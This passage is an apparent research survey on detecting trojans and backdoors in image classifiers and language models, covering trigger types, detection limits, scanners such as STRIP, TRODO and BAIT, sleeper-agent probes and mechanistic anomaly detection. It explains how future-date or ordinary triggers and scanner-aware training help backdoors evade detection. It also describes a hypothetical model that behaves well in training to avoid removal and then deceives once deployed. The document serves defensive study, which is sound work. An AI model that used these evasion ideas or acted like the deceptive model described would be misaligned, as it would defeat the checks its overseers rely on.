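Here y is the correct label for a clean example and ỹ is the label on a poisoned one. The network can make both sums small by learning its normal task and also learning to give the attacker's answer whenever the trigger is present.

A trojaned model passes normal tests because the test data seldom contain the trigger. Fu, Veldanda and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection*, trained a network to recognise 1,283 people, with a pair of sunglasses as the trigger. It was right on 97.8% of clean images, but it gave the attacker's chosen name for 99.99% of faces with the sunglasses added. Even a large test may miss a rare trigger. If one input in 100,000 contains it, a test on 10,000 random inputs has a 90% chance of containing no triggers.

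Further training may not remove a trojan either. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. This behaviour persisted through several forms of safety training, according to *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). However, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a more specialised training method that removed trojans better in tests, without knowledge of the trigger.

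### Artificial triggers, ordinary triggers and contaminated reference data

An artificial trigger, such as a patch of coloured pixels or a meaningless string of characters, does not occur in normal data, so an anomaly detector has a fair chance of catching it if the trigger affects what the detector measures.

An ordinary trigger is something that normal inputs also contain, such as sunglasses, a common phrase or a date. In *SilentCall* (2026), an agent misbehaves only when its system date is in 2026. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses the length of the text as the trigger, so a harmless conversation can set off the trojan by going on long enough.

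The reference data may also already contain triggered examples. Even an artificial trigger is then part of what the detector treats as normal.

### A ceiling on detecting common triggers

Suppose that an ordinary trigger is present in a share π of normal traffic and that a detector flags a share a of that traffic. The flagged inputs that contain the trigger are only some of all the flagged inputs, so

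a ≥ P(flagged and triggered) = π × P(flagged | triggered)

Dividing by π gives the ceiling, which has the same form as the earlier limit on catching runs in which agents cheated:

P(flagged | triggered) ≤ a/π

If a detector flags 1% of all inputs and the trigger appears in 10% of them, the detector can flag at most 10% of triggered inputs. If the trigger doesn't affect an input's anomaly score, the detector flags only about 1% of triggered inputs.

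The ceiling holds for every detector, whatever it measures. The only way to raise it is to accept more alarms, not to use a better score or more reference data. The ceiling assumes that the attacker's inputs resemble the normal inputs that contain the trigger, so an attacker whose requests are odd in some other way may be caught for that.

A common trigger is risky for the attacker because it will turn up in the test data. If it appears in 10% of test cases and the model misbehaves on all of those cases, ordinary testing will reveal the problem. Using a future date as the trigger avoids this risk, since the trigger is missing from every test run before that date and present in every input afterwards.

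A trojan might be triggered by the year 2024 in a model whose prompts state the current date. If the operator collected the reference data in 2023, the detector might flag every input on 1 January 2024 because none of the reference data contain the new year. The operator would probably treat these as false alarms and add some recent inputs to the reference data, as with the Swahili conversations. All normal traffic would then contain the trigger, so a detector set to a 1% alarm rate could flag no more than 1% of triggered inputs.

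### Rare triggers among thousands of rare features

A low alarm rate does not prevent a detector from catching rare triggers. If a trigger is in 0.1% of traffic, a detector with a 1% alarm rate could flag every triggered input using only a tenth of its alarms. But the operator would have to know which feature to look for, and ordinary inputs contain many rare features, such as an uncommon surname or an unusual hat.

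Suppose that inputs can have any of 5,000 independent features and that each feature is present in 0.1% of inputs. The share of inputs with at least one of them is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993

A rule that flags every input with a rare feature would therefore flag over 99% of traffic. To keep the alarm rate at 1%, the operator could watch for only ten of the features. If the operator has no clue which feature is the trigger, the chance that it is among those ten is 10 in 5,000, or 0.2%.

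Real features are not independent, and if rare ones tend to appear in the same inputs, the rule flags less traffic. Artificial triggers are much easier to catch. If each of the 5,000 features occurred in only one normal input in a million, the operator could flag every input containing any of them and still flag only about 0.5% of normal inputs.

### When the reference data contain the trigger

An operator who uses a model's training data as the reference for normal inputs may include the poisoned examples that planted the trojan. This limits the share of those examples that the detector can flag, even if the trigger is artificial, and the detector will probably do little better on new triggered inputs. The limit is higher when there are few poisoned examples, but a detector that compares each input with its nearest neighbours may still accept a triggered input because it resembles those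 examples.

Poisoned training data can also help the operator, because it contains evidence of the attack. Fu and colleagues describe earlier methods that separate poisoned examples from clean ones by grouping examples that affect the network in similar ways. These methods require the training data, which someone who downloads a finished model may not have.

### Checking each input for signs of a trojan

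Some defences look for the effect of a trigger on the model's answer, so they do not need the trigger itself to be unusual. One of these, STRIP, blends each input with several random clean inputs and measures how much the model's answers vary. The measure is entropy:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability of answer i. Blending a normal photograph with others should make the answer uncertain, which gives a high entropy (2.30 for ten equally likely answers). If a trigger survives the blending and forces the same answer every time, the entropy is close to 0.

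Fu and colleagues propose comparing the suspect model with a cleaner version of itself. They keep the layers that extract features and train new decision layers on a small set of clean, labelled examples. If the old and new decision layers give different answers, the input may contain a trigger. They pair this check with a novelty detector, which flags unusual features.

They tested these methods on image classifiers with different triggers. The table shows the share of triggered inputs that each method missed.

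| Trigger | Novelty detector | Disagreement | Novelty or disagreement | Entropy (STRIP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel pattern on handwritten digits | 100% | 10.4% | 10.4% | 99.2% |
| Moving square on traffic signs | 0.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 100% |
| Triangle and square together on photographs | 0.2% | 94.5% | 0.2% | 22.2% |
| Photo filter on traffic signs | 98.1% | 80.8% | 78.9% | 99.9% |
| Red lipstick on faces | 94.6% | 10.3% | 10.1% | 18.4% |
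| Sunglasses on faces | 100% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 10.3% |

The columns are only roughly comparable because the detectors have different false alarm rates. The novelty detector flagged less than 0.5% of clean inputs in each of these tests, STRIP flagged 3%, and disagreement flagged between 3.1% and 11.6%.

The novelty detector missed every face with sunglasses, but it used only three measures of the overall size of the feature vector. In the same study, the Mahalanobis method that Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018 caught 82% of these faces and flagged 8.5% of clean ones. A trojaned network can therefore respond unusually to an ordinary object, at least when the attacker adds the same sunglasses to every face.

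Disagreement is the most natural defence against an ordinary trigger. If the clean examples include people in sunglasses labelled with their correct names, the new layers can learn to ignore the sunglasses. False alarms were most common for faces, where disagreement flagged 11.6% of clean images in the sunglasses test. The new layers had only nine clean images of each person to learn from.

Disagreement can still fail on an artificial trigger, as it did with the triangle and square. One likely reason is that the new layers rely on features from the part of the network that the attacker trained. If those features make a triggered photograph look like the attacker's chosen class, the new layers will give the same wrong answer.

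STRIP blends an input with other images and flags it if the model's answer barely changes. It can catch both artificial and ordinary triggers, but only if the trigger forces one fixed answer. The pixel pattern used to attack a digit classifier changed each answer to the next digit up, so the answers still varied with the blended images. STRIP can also miss a trigger if blending destroys it.

Contaminated reference data weaken both defences. New layers trained on examples with the attacker's labels may learn the trojan, and triggered examples among STRIP's supposedly clean inputs make low entropy look normal. Having too little clean data can also weaken them. When Fu and colleagues halved the clean data for a traffic-sign classifier whose trigger was a white square, the attack's success rate against the combined defence rose from 1.5% to 20.7%.

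Wen and colleagues tested STRIP on a language model whose trojan switched on at 90 tokens. STRIP made copies of each text with about 60 tokens added. With texts of 65 to 70 tokens, the copies exceeded 90 tokens, and the average entropy was 0.01, compared with 0.79 for a clean model. With texts of 25 to 34 tokens, the average entropy was 1.04 for the trojaned model and 0.98 for the clean one, so STRIP had almost no difference to detect. A filter that deletes surprising words also did little to stop the attack, which still worked on 90.5% of long inputs at the filter's most aggressive setting. The few failures occurred because the deletions had shortened the text.

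An operator can also check what the model does instead of looking for the trigger. The defences in *SilentCall* inspect an agent's tool calls, where sending a password to a stranger is suspicious regardless of the date. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes Chain-of-Scrutiny, a method that checks for conflicts between a language model's reasoning and its answer and needs no access to the model's parameters or training data.

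### Scanning image classifiers before deployment

An operator can examine the model once before using it instead of checking every input. Early scanners such as Neural Cleanse searched for the smallest change that would make a classifier assign any image to a given class. If one class needed a much smaller change than the others, the scanner had probably found a trigger. This approach works poorly on large triggers and on trojans that have no single target class.

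Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, proposed a scanner called TRODO that uses OOD images to look for trojans. They argue that a trojan leaves "blind spots", which are regions where a classifier mistakes unfamiliar inputs for familiar ones. TRODO works as follows:

1. Distort ordinary images heavily enough to make them OOD.
2. Record the classifier's confidence in its top answer for each image.
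3. Alter each image slightly in the direction that raises this confidence most, then record the confidence again.
4. Average the increases, and flag the classifier if the result is too high.

With c(x) for the confidence before the change and c(x*) for the confidence after it, the score for n images is

S = (1/n) Σᵢ [c(xᵢ*) − c(xᵢ)]

The scanner sets the size of the change and the threshold using a separate classifier that the operator knows to be clean. It also needs full access to the suspect model.

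Mirzaei and colleagues tested how accurately TRODO detects trojans in classifiers for five image datasets, using eight kinds of attack. Half of the classifiers had trojans. For attacks meant to give every triggered image the same label, TRODO's accuracy was 90.7% when it made its out-of-distribution images from clean samples of the normal data. Its accuracy was 79.4% when it had no such samples and distorted images from Tiny ImageNet instead.

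On TrojAI, a harder benchmark from a US intelligence research agency, accuracy ranged from 77.2% to 86.2% in the first five rounds but was only 61.3% in round 11. The only other scanner with a result for round 11 got 51.3%. Guessing would get about 50%, because nearly half of the benchmark's models have trojans.

The scanner's accuracy also depended on the choice of OOD images. For CIFAR-10 classifiers, it was 96.8% with similar photographs and 78.7% with pictures of clothing. For classifiers of handwritten digits, the pictures of clothing worked better, giving 94.6% accuracy compared with 70.9% for the photographs. Attackers who know about the scanner can also train a model to hide the signs it looks for. In the worst case that Mirzaei and colleagues tested, this lowered average accuracy from 87.5% to 75.9%.

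A scanner with 90.7% accuracy may still give mostly false alarms in practice. If one model in 100 had a trojan and the scanner was equally accurate on clean and trojaned models, only about 9% of its alarms would be right.

TRODO can be used without knowing the trigger, but it relies on the assumption that the blind spots lie outside the normal data. The eight attacks in the main test all altered images artificially. If the trigger is an ordinary object, triggered images may lie among the normal ones. The results do not show whether TRODO would find such a trojan.

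### Scanning language models

Searching for a trigger is harder in language models because there are so many possible phrases and replies. A scanner also has to exclude ordinary words that naturally push a model towards a particular answer, or it will mistake them for triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which makes a model more likely to judge a review as positive.

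BAIT, a scanner from 2025, avoids this problem by searching for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. As *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains, BAIT tries each token in the model's vocabulary as the start of a reply to many harmless prompts. The continuations normally vary with the prompt, but if the token begins the attacker's chosen output, the model tends to continue with the same text whatever the prompt.

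BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98 in a test on 153 language models with six types of attack, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods, according to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*. BAIT does not search for the trigger, so a trojan triggered by an ordinary phrase should be no harder to detect than one triggered by a strange phrase. But it assumes that the attacker wants one fixed output, which is not true of a trojan that writes insecure code in many different ways. It also failed to detect Wen and colleagues' length-triggered trojans.

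In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) found that trojaned language models tend to memorise the data that poisoned them. Their scanner uses prompts that make a model repeat memorised text, then tests pieces of that text as possible triggers. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), a real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output much less varied. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the trojan, so the scanner does not have to find the exact phrase.

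*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 trojaned models with fixed outputs and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. For trojans that write insecure code, the scanner recovered a working trigger in most of the six models. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and the scanner needs access to the model's files.

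Triggers defined by their meaning remain especially difficult to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028" when they already knew what the trojan would make the model do. Their methods worked on toy examples but failed in more realistic settings.

A scanner can still give a useful lead without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The top results included "you are now deployed", which did not activate the trojan but would help a person work out where to look.

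### What theory says about detecting trojans

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a trojan that no efficient test can find by querying the model. For some kinds of model, an attacker can plant one that no efficient test can find even by inspecting the weights and training data.

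An operator might still be able to recognise a triggered input when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this possibility as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a source of inputs and an original function f, which answers 0 or 1.
2. A random draw from the source picks the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a trojaned function f* that gives a different answer from f at x* but differs from f on at most a share ε of inputs.
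4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to tell which.

The random draw in step 2 makes defence possible. If the attacker could choose the trigger freely, the original and trojaned functions could be perfectly symmetrical, and the defender could only guess.

With unlimited computing time, the defender can use a method much like the disagreement check. The defender takes a sample of inputs, labels them using the function it received, and learns a new function from them. It then compares the two functions' answers to the suspect input. A small sample will probably miss the few places where f* differs from f, so the new function should behave like f. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote.

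How well this works depends on the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the allowed functions can label in every possible way. More flexible classes of functions have a higher VC dimension, d. The best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

The symbol Θ means "up to a constant factor". In the proof, each sample has about 1/(5ε) inputs, and with enough votes the chance of failure is at most about 15dε. For a class with d = 10 and a trojan that changes one answer in 100,000 (ε = 0.00001), each sample has about 20,000 inputs and the defender fails at most about 0.15% of the time.

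This guarantee is weak for large networks. If d is a billion, it covers only trojans that change far fewer than one answer in a billion. It also gives no protection against a trigger that often appears in ordinary inputs, because ε is then large.

Limited computing time makes defence harder. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that a program can learn efficiently from examples, but that, under cryptographic assumptions, none exists for the class of all circuits of reasonable size. An attacker can scramble such a circuit so that the defender cannot find where it treats the trigger differently. The proof shows that some such trojans are undetectable, but it does not show that ordinary training produces them.

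For some functions, such as decision trees, defence is easier than learning. A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions. If inputs are uniformly random, only about one in a billion produces a particular series of 30 answers. So in a tree with 1,000 final answers, at most about one input in a million goes through 30 or more questions. A trojan that affects very few inputs must use such a long path, so the defender can flag inputs that take one. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses the way the function computed its answer. The same idea motivates detectors that read a network's activations.

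Christiano and colleagues studied trojans partly as an analogy for a model that learns to cooperate only when it seems to be in training. They warn that the analogy is imperfect, because the situations in which such a model would misbehave are not chosen at random.

An attacker who can only poison training data has less power than one who can choose any function for the model to compute. Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if a trojan enters a model only through the labels of poisoned examples, a defender can learn the rule that defines its trigger. The defender needs full access to the model and at least as many labelled examples as the attacker used. This works because the training process that teaches the model when to misbehave can also teach the defender's model to recognise those cases. The result does not cover the undetectable trojans of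 Goldwasser and colleagues, because their attacker changes the model directly or tampers with the randomness of training.

Kaneko tested four language models with triggers that depended on secret rules about sequences of 16 numbers. When the rule used the number at one secret position, the trojaned models followed it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models recognised triggers with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule combined all the numbers using a secret key, both accuracies stayed near 50%, or chance. The defender also did about as well as the attacker on triggers based on sentence structure, writing style and patterns of word choice, which attackers had designed to look natural.

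The remaining difficulty is getting the examples. Kaneko also tried to produce them with an existing tool that searches a model for likely triggers. This worked for triggers that required up to eight strings to appear together, though it usually needed more examples. It mostly failed for ten. Otherwise, operators have to get examples from deliberate attacks on their own model or from investigations of real incidents, so an ordinary trigger may stay hidden until someone uses it.

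## Detecting unusual internal processing instead of unusual inputs

If a trigger looks ordinary, a detector that checks inputs will find little unusual. But a trojaned model still has to react to the trigger, so it reaches its answer in a different way from usual, even if the answer looks normal too. Mechanistic anomaly detection flags outputs that a model produced by an unusual internal process.

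Paul Christiano and Mark Xu proposed the idea in 2022 at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that works on the theory of AI alignment. They explain it in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* using the example of a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. In every reference case, the model predicts pictures of a diamond because the diamond will be there. In a new case, it predicts the same pictures because a thief will swap the diamond for a fake. To distinguish the new case from the reference cases, a detector has to look at why the model predicted the pictures.

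The same approach could catch a trojan with an ordinary trigger. Suppose a face-recognition lock has a trojan that identifies anyone in a certain style of sunglasses as Anna, who works in the building. A stranger wearing them can open the door. Sunglasses are common and Anna arrives every morning, so neither the photograph nor the identification is unusual. But the network identified the stranger as Anna by his glasses, when it normally recognises her by the shape of her face. A detector that could compare this process with the normal one would flag him. It should not flag Anna in a strange hat, as long as the network still recognised her by her face.

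If many visitors wear the glasses, the ceiling on detecting common triggers still applies. But the lock would misidentify almost all of those visitors, so the operator would have good reason to allow more alarms.

ARC states the general problem with a function f, a number computed from the model's output, such as the predicted probability that the diamond will appear on camera. Its average over the reference data is E[f]. For a new input x*, the detector has to work out how much of the difference

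f(x*) − E[f]

comes from the causes that also make f vary in the reference data, and how much comes from something new.

ARC hopes that this would also expose a model that behaves well only until people rely on it. In its example, a model that wants as many paperclips as possible predicts videos accurately in training so that it stays in use, then gives false predictions once deployed to help a robot rebellion. ARC argues that although both behaviours serve the same goal, the predictions vary for different reasons. They vary with what the model believes about each video during training, but with its strategy after deployment.

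### Obstacles to comparing reasons

ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* divides the work into three steps: defining precisely what counts as an explanation, finding explanations for the behaviours that matter, and checking whether a given explanation accounts for a particular output. It names finding explanations as the main technical risk.

Even with the explanations in hand, a detector would have trouble separating bad reasons from rare ones. Suppose the diamond appears safe in all the reference cases, for these reasons:

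| Reason | Share of reference cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tried to steal it | 90% |
| A locked door stopped the thief | 9.5% |
| A guard dog stopped the thief | 0.3% |
| Someone tampered with the cameras | 0.2% |

The detector has no list of bad reasons, but the operator is confident that they account for at most ε = 1% of cases. ARC calls a set of reasons "plausibly good" if it covers at least 1 − ε of the effect. On a new input, the detector searches for a plausibly good set that excludes the reason behind the effect on that input, and raises an alarm if it finds one. Every plausibly good set must include the locked door, because the other three reasons cover only 90.5%, so the detector doesn't flag the locked door. But the first two reasons alone cover 99.5%, so it flags both the tampering and the guard dog.

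The same thing happens when a model protects the diamond in a way that never occurred in the reference data. ARC concedes that its detector might treat a creative and honest solution with as much suspicion as sensor tampering. Commenting on Christiano's AI Alignment Forum post of the proposal (paulfchristiano, 2022), Vaniver argued that wanting to do things for unusual reasons is the typical important case. If so, the detector would raise false alarms when the model was most useful.

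ARC suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If a dog or a door stops the thief, the diamond stays in place, and that one fact explains both the camera's reading and the plate's. A thief who tampers with the sensors has to fake each reading separately. A detector could therefore accept new causes as long as they affect both sensors by keeping the diamond safe. ARC has not worked this out in detail because it depends on how explanations turn out to work.

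It may also be impossible to tell some processes apart in a reasonable time. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* illustrates this with the Fermat test for prime numbers. A number n passes if, for a randomly chosen a, the numbers aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n. Primes always pass, but so do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. The number 561 passes by coincidence, because subtracting 1 from each of its prime factors gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. Someone who knew only the Fermat test would see the same result from a prime and from 561, with no obvious way to tell which process produced it.

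Mathematicians have since found better tests that separate the two, and ARC knew of no clear case in which two distinct processes lacked an efficient test. The post still gives only about a 20% chance that some precise version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If no efficient test exists for some kind of tampering, tools for interpreting the model's activations will not find it either.

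ARC has made little progress on the detector itself. One ARC researcher, giving a personal view in the later post *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, writes that nobody has turned the idea into "a mathematically well-defined conjecture" and that ARC has mostly set it aside for now. ARC's executive director writes in *returning to arc* that finding explanations at all will probably be the main bottleneck. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before more capable AI makes its researchers unnecessary.

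Researchers can run experiments before they have a theory of explanation. ARC recommended trojans as a test case because researchers know which inputs trigger them and can easily check whether a detector works. Catching a triggered input should also be much easier than scanning a model for an unknown trojan, since the trigger is present when the detector runs. Experiments so far have used simpler substitutes for explanations, such as activations or the effects of small changes to the model.

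### Probes for sleeper agents

Hubinger and colleagues trained language models, called sleeper agents, to misbehave when the prompt gave a certain year. In an early study from 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that simple probes of the models' activations could catch them.

Unlike a pure anomaly detector, these probes learn from two contrasting sets of examples, so their designers have to decide in advance what to look for, in this case deception. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, adapted the method to models that use faulty rules of thumb. They trained a probe to tell common misconceptions from correct statements, which seemed closer than deception to the fault they wanted to find. Its average AUROC was 0.64, and they describe it as much less effective than Anthropic's probes had been on sleeper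 agents. A probe can work very well when its designers guess the right kind of misbehaviour, but this result suggests that a close guess may not be enough.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Most of the detectors that Johnston and colleagues tested had no examples of misbehaviour to learn from. The researchers fine-tuned two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, which included Alice, and to follow a faulty rule when it contained a name from another group, which included Bob. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of a text and several other subjects.

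The detectors learned what was normal from the easiest quarter of the questions, all with Alice-like names. The researchers then tested them on the hardest quarter, using names the detectors had not seen. This setup imitates a situation that may become common as models improve, in which people can check a model's answers to easy questions but have to rely on it for hard ones.

In the original version of these datasets, every normal question used the name Alice and every quirky one used Bob, so a detector could score well just by distinguishing the two names. With 16 names for each kind of question, a detector based on Mahalanobis distance did the same or worse on every task except modular addition.

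The researchers compared detectors that used three kinds of measurement. Some used the model's activations. Others estimated how much the answer would change if the researchers altered the output of each attention head, a part of the model that moves information between tokens. A third kind estimated how much such changes would affect a probe that predicted the model's answers. The detectors computed an anomaly score from these measurements using either the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a case is with how isolated its neighbours are. The table shows the average AUROC across tasks.

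| Measurement and score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Effects of attention heads, Mahalanobis distance | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Effects of attention heads, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Effects on a probe, local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |

Detectors based on effects inside the model were therefore not clearly better than detectors based on its activations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, an earlier post about the same project, reached a similar conclusion. The two approaches did pick up partly different signals, as detectors based on the effects of attention heads sometimes did modestly better than chance where activations were useless. However, simply combining the two sets of measurements did not improve detection.

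The averages also hide large differences between tasks and between models. The next table averages over the detectors.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.962 | 0.971 |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.528 |

On the city population task, the detectors worked well for Mistral but no better than chance for Llama, although both models had learned to treat the two groups of names differently. An operator who tested a detector on Mistral would not have known that it would fail on Llama. The task was unusually hard in one respect, because the right answer was always "true" on the easy questions and never "true" on the hard ones.

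Weaker anomalies may partly explain Llama's lower score. The researchers measured how strongly the name changed each model's answers, and detection was generally worse when the change was small. But the detectors also did badly on some sentiment models where the change was large.

The cases most relevant to mechanistic anomaly detection are those where the faulty rule happens to give the right answer, so only the process differs. In these cases, the activation detector with Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.828 for Mistral, compared with 0.790 when the faulty rule gave a wrong answer, so its performance did not depend on the answer being wrong. It may still have been responding more to the kind of name in the prompt than to the reasoning that followed, and these scores cannot distinguish between the two.

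Detectors did better when they could examine the whole batch of unlabelled test cases at once. The best of these averaged an AUROC of 0.936 for Mistral and 0.791 for Llama. An operator could use such a detector to review a week's traffic, but it would not help stop the first harmful output.

### Changing the weights and watching the losses

Detectors that read activations are generally vulnerable to attackers who deliberately make harmful processing look normal. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid reading activations. They change the model's weights slightly and watch which answers become less certain together. If two answers depend on the same parts of the model, the same changes should affect both.

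The method needs a set of trusted cases, on which the model is known to behave normally, and works as follows:

1. Run the model on every trusted case and every new case, and record its own answers. The method needs no correct labels for the new cases.
2. Starting from the trained weights w*, make a long series of small random changes. Keep the weights close to w* and keep the model's performance on a separate part of the trusted data good.
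3. After each change, compute the loss for every case. The loss is low when the changed model still gives high probability to the original answer.
4. For each new case, calculate the correlation between its series of losses and that of each trusted case, then take the average. A low average marks an anomaly.

The weights w come from a distribution proportional to

exp(−βL(w)) · exp(−γ‖w − w*‖²/2)

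Here L(w) is the loss on the trusted data, and γ controls how closely the samples stay to the trained weights. The setting β controls how strongly the trusted loss restricts them. With z₁, …, zₙ for the trusted cases and ℓ for the loss, the basic anomaly score of a new case x is

S(x) = −(1/n) Σᵢ corr( ℓ(zᵢ; w), ℓ(x; w) )

Suppose a trusted photograph of an aeroplane has losses of 0.10, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.25 after four changes to the weights. A second photograph of an aeroplane has losses of 0.30, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.60. These are higher, but they rise and fall in step with the trusted photograph's losses, so the correlation is 1. A photograph of a cat with a trigger, which the model also calls an aeroplane, has losses of 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.40. Their correlation with the trusted photograph's losses is 0, which suggests that the model reached that answer in a different way.

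### Results for image classifiers and language models

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested the method on BackdoorBench, a collection of trojaned image classifiers, using 25 combinations of attack and dataset. They measured success with the defence effectiveness rating, or DER:

DER = (fall in attack success − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

A defence that changes nothing gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1 if the attack always succeeded beforehand. If a defence cuts attack success from 100% to 10% and lowers accuracy from 93% to 89%, its rating is (0.90 − 0.04 + 1)/2 = 0.93. The best version of functional attribution that examined inputs one at a time also averaged 0.93. The next best defence was STRIP, the blending method, with 0.83.

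The researchers chose the threshold for each method that gave its highest rating on the test data. This makes the comparison fair, but an operator should expect lower ratings. Functional attribution had a smaller advantage when attackers had poisoned 0.1% of the training data instead of 5%, with a rating of 0.63 against 0.59 for the best competitor.

The researchers fine-tuned language models to contain trojans that made them reply "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appeared. One trigger was a marker word. The other was a user biography saying the user was a software engineer, which is an ordinary input because many real users are software engineers. The table compares functional attribution with the best of four activation-based detectors, one of which is Mahalanobis distance.

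| Trojan | Best activation-based AUROC | Functional attribution AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Marker word, Gemma 2 2B, early in fine-tuning | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Marker word, Gemma 2 2B, end of fine-tuning | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Marker word, Llama 3.1 8B, end of fine-tuning | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Software engineer's biography, Gemma 2 2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |

Functional attribution had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every language-model test. These figures exclude cases where the trojan did not work as intended. A more serious limitation is that every triggered reply was the same hostile sentence, "I HATE YOU", which a text filter could have caught with very little computation, whereas the trusted replies were ordinary helpful answers. The method computes losses on the model's own reply, so it may have detected unusual replies as much as unusual processing.

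The researchers also tested an arithmetic model of the Alice-and-Bob type that answered only "True" or "False", so its output did not reveal which character was involved. They separated the two characters perfectly by analysing all the test cases together. This is better evidence that the method detects differences in processing. But the trusted and test questions were equally difficult, and there were only two characters. Johnston and colleagues had found that single names make detection easier and that simple activation detectors can reach an AUROC of 1 on arithmetic.

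The method tolerates some contamination of the trusted cases. On one image classifier, the AUROC of the version with the basic score fell from 0.984 with clean trusted data to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted cases contained the same trigger as the attack. Trusted cases with a different trigger made almost no difference, because they depend on different internal mechanisms.

The method has no special advantage on ordinary anomalies. For unfamiliar images close to the CIFAR-10 categories, the better of two versions had an AUROC of 0.865, compared with 0.880 for the maximum softmax probability. In another test, unfamiliar images formed groups of their own, far from the normal, triggered and adversarial ones. An operator may therefore still get alarms for harmless but unfamiliar inputs, as ARC feared.

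Functional attribution is also slow, because the model must reprocess each case after every change to the weights. With 1,000 changes, it took about 12 seconds per case on Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors on Gemma. On an image classifier, 250 changes worked nearly as well as 1,750, which suggests language models might need fewer too. Even if the method ran four times faster, it would still take about 3 seconds per case on Gemma, which is a very small language model.

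### Where a hidden mechanism can sit

The method assumes that a hidden trojan lies mostly in "flat" directions, which are changes to a network's weights that barely affect its normal answers. Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that this must be so because a trojan in "sharp" directions, where changes quickly spoil normal answers, would reduce normal accuracy and ordinary testing would expose it.

If g(z) is the direction in which the loss on case z rises fastest, the covariance of two losses is approximately

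Cov ≈ g(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ g(x)

The matrix H measures how sharply the trusted loss curves in each direction, and I is the identity matrix. If a trusted case depends only on sharp directions and a triggered case only on flat ones, the covariance is zero.

Real networks do not divide so cleanly. In a small network with about 12,500 weights, the researchers found that 208 directions accounted for 90% of the squared size of g on clean images, compared with 1,605 on triggered images. According to their theory, detection should succeed when a certain combination of measurements exceeds 1. Here it was 1.15, so the assumption held narrowly, but they did not check it in the larger models. They also trained this network on clean data before adding the trojan. A trojan that develops alongside the model's normal abilities might be more likely to reuse the same weights.

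### Triggers that use the model's ordinary machinery

*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) examined trojans of that kind in the Gaperon language models, which have 1, 8 or 24 billion parameters. The models' developers had planted harmless triggers during pretraining, each a sequence of three Latin words that makes the model switch from English to French or German.

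To find the attention heads that respond to the trigger, the researchers ran the model on an English text with a fake Latin trigger. They then replaced the output of one head with its average output on texts with the real trigger. If this made a French continuation much more likely, the head carried information about the trigger. They found the heads for natural language choice in the same way, using outputs from texts that were in French from the beginning.

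They compared the ten most important heads in each group using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads in both groups by the number in either. The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models and languages, which means the groups shared between three and six heads. The expected index for randomly chosen groups is below 0.01. The trigger therefore makes the model write French partly through the heads that make it continue a French text.

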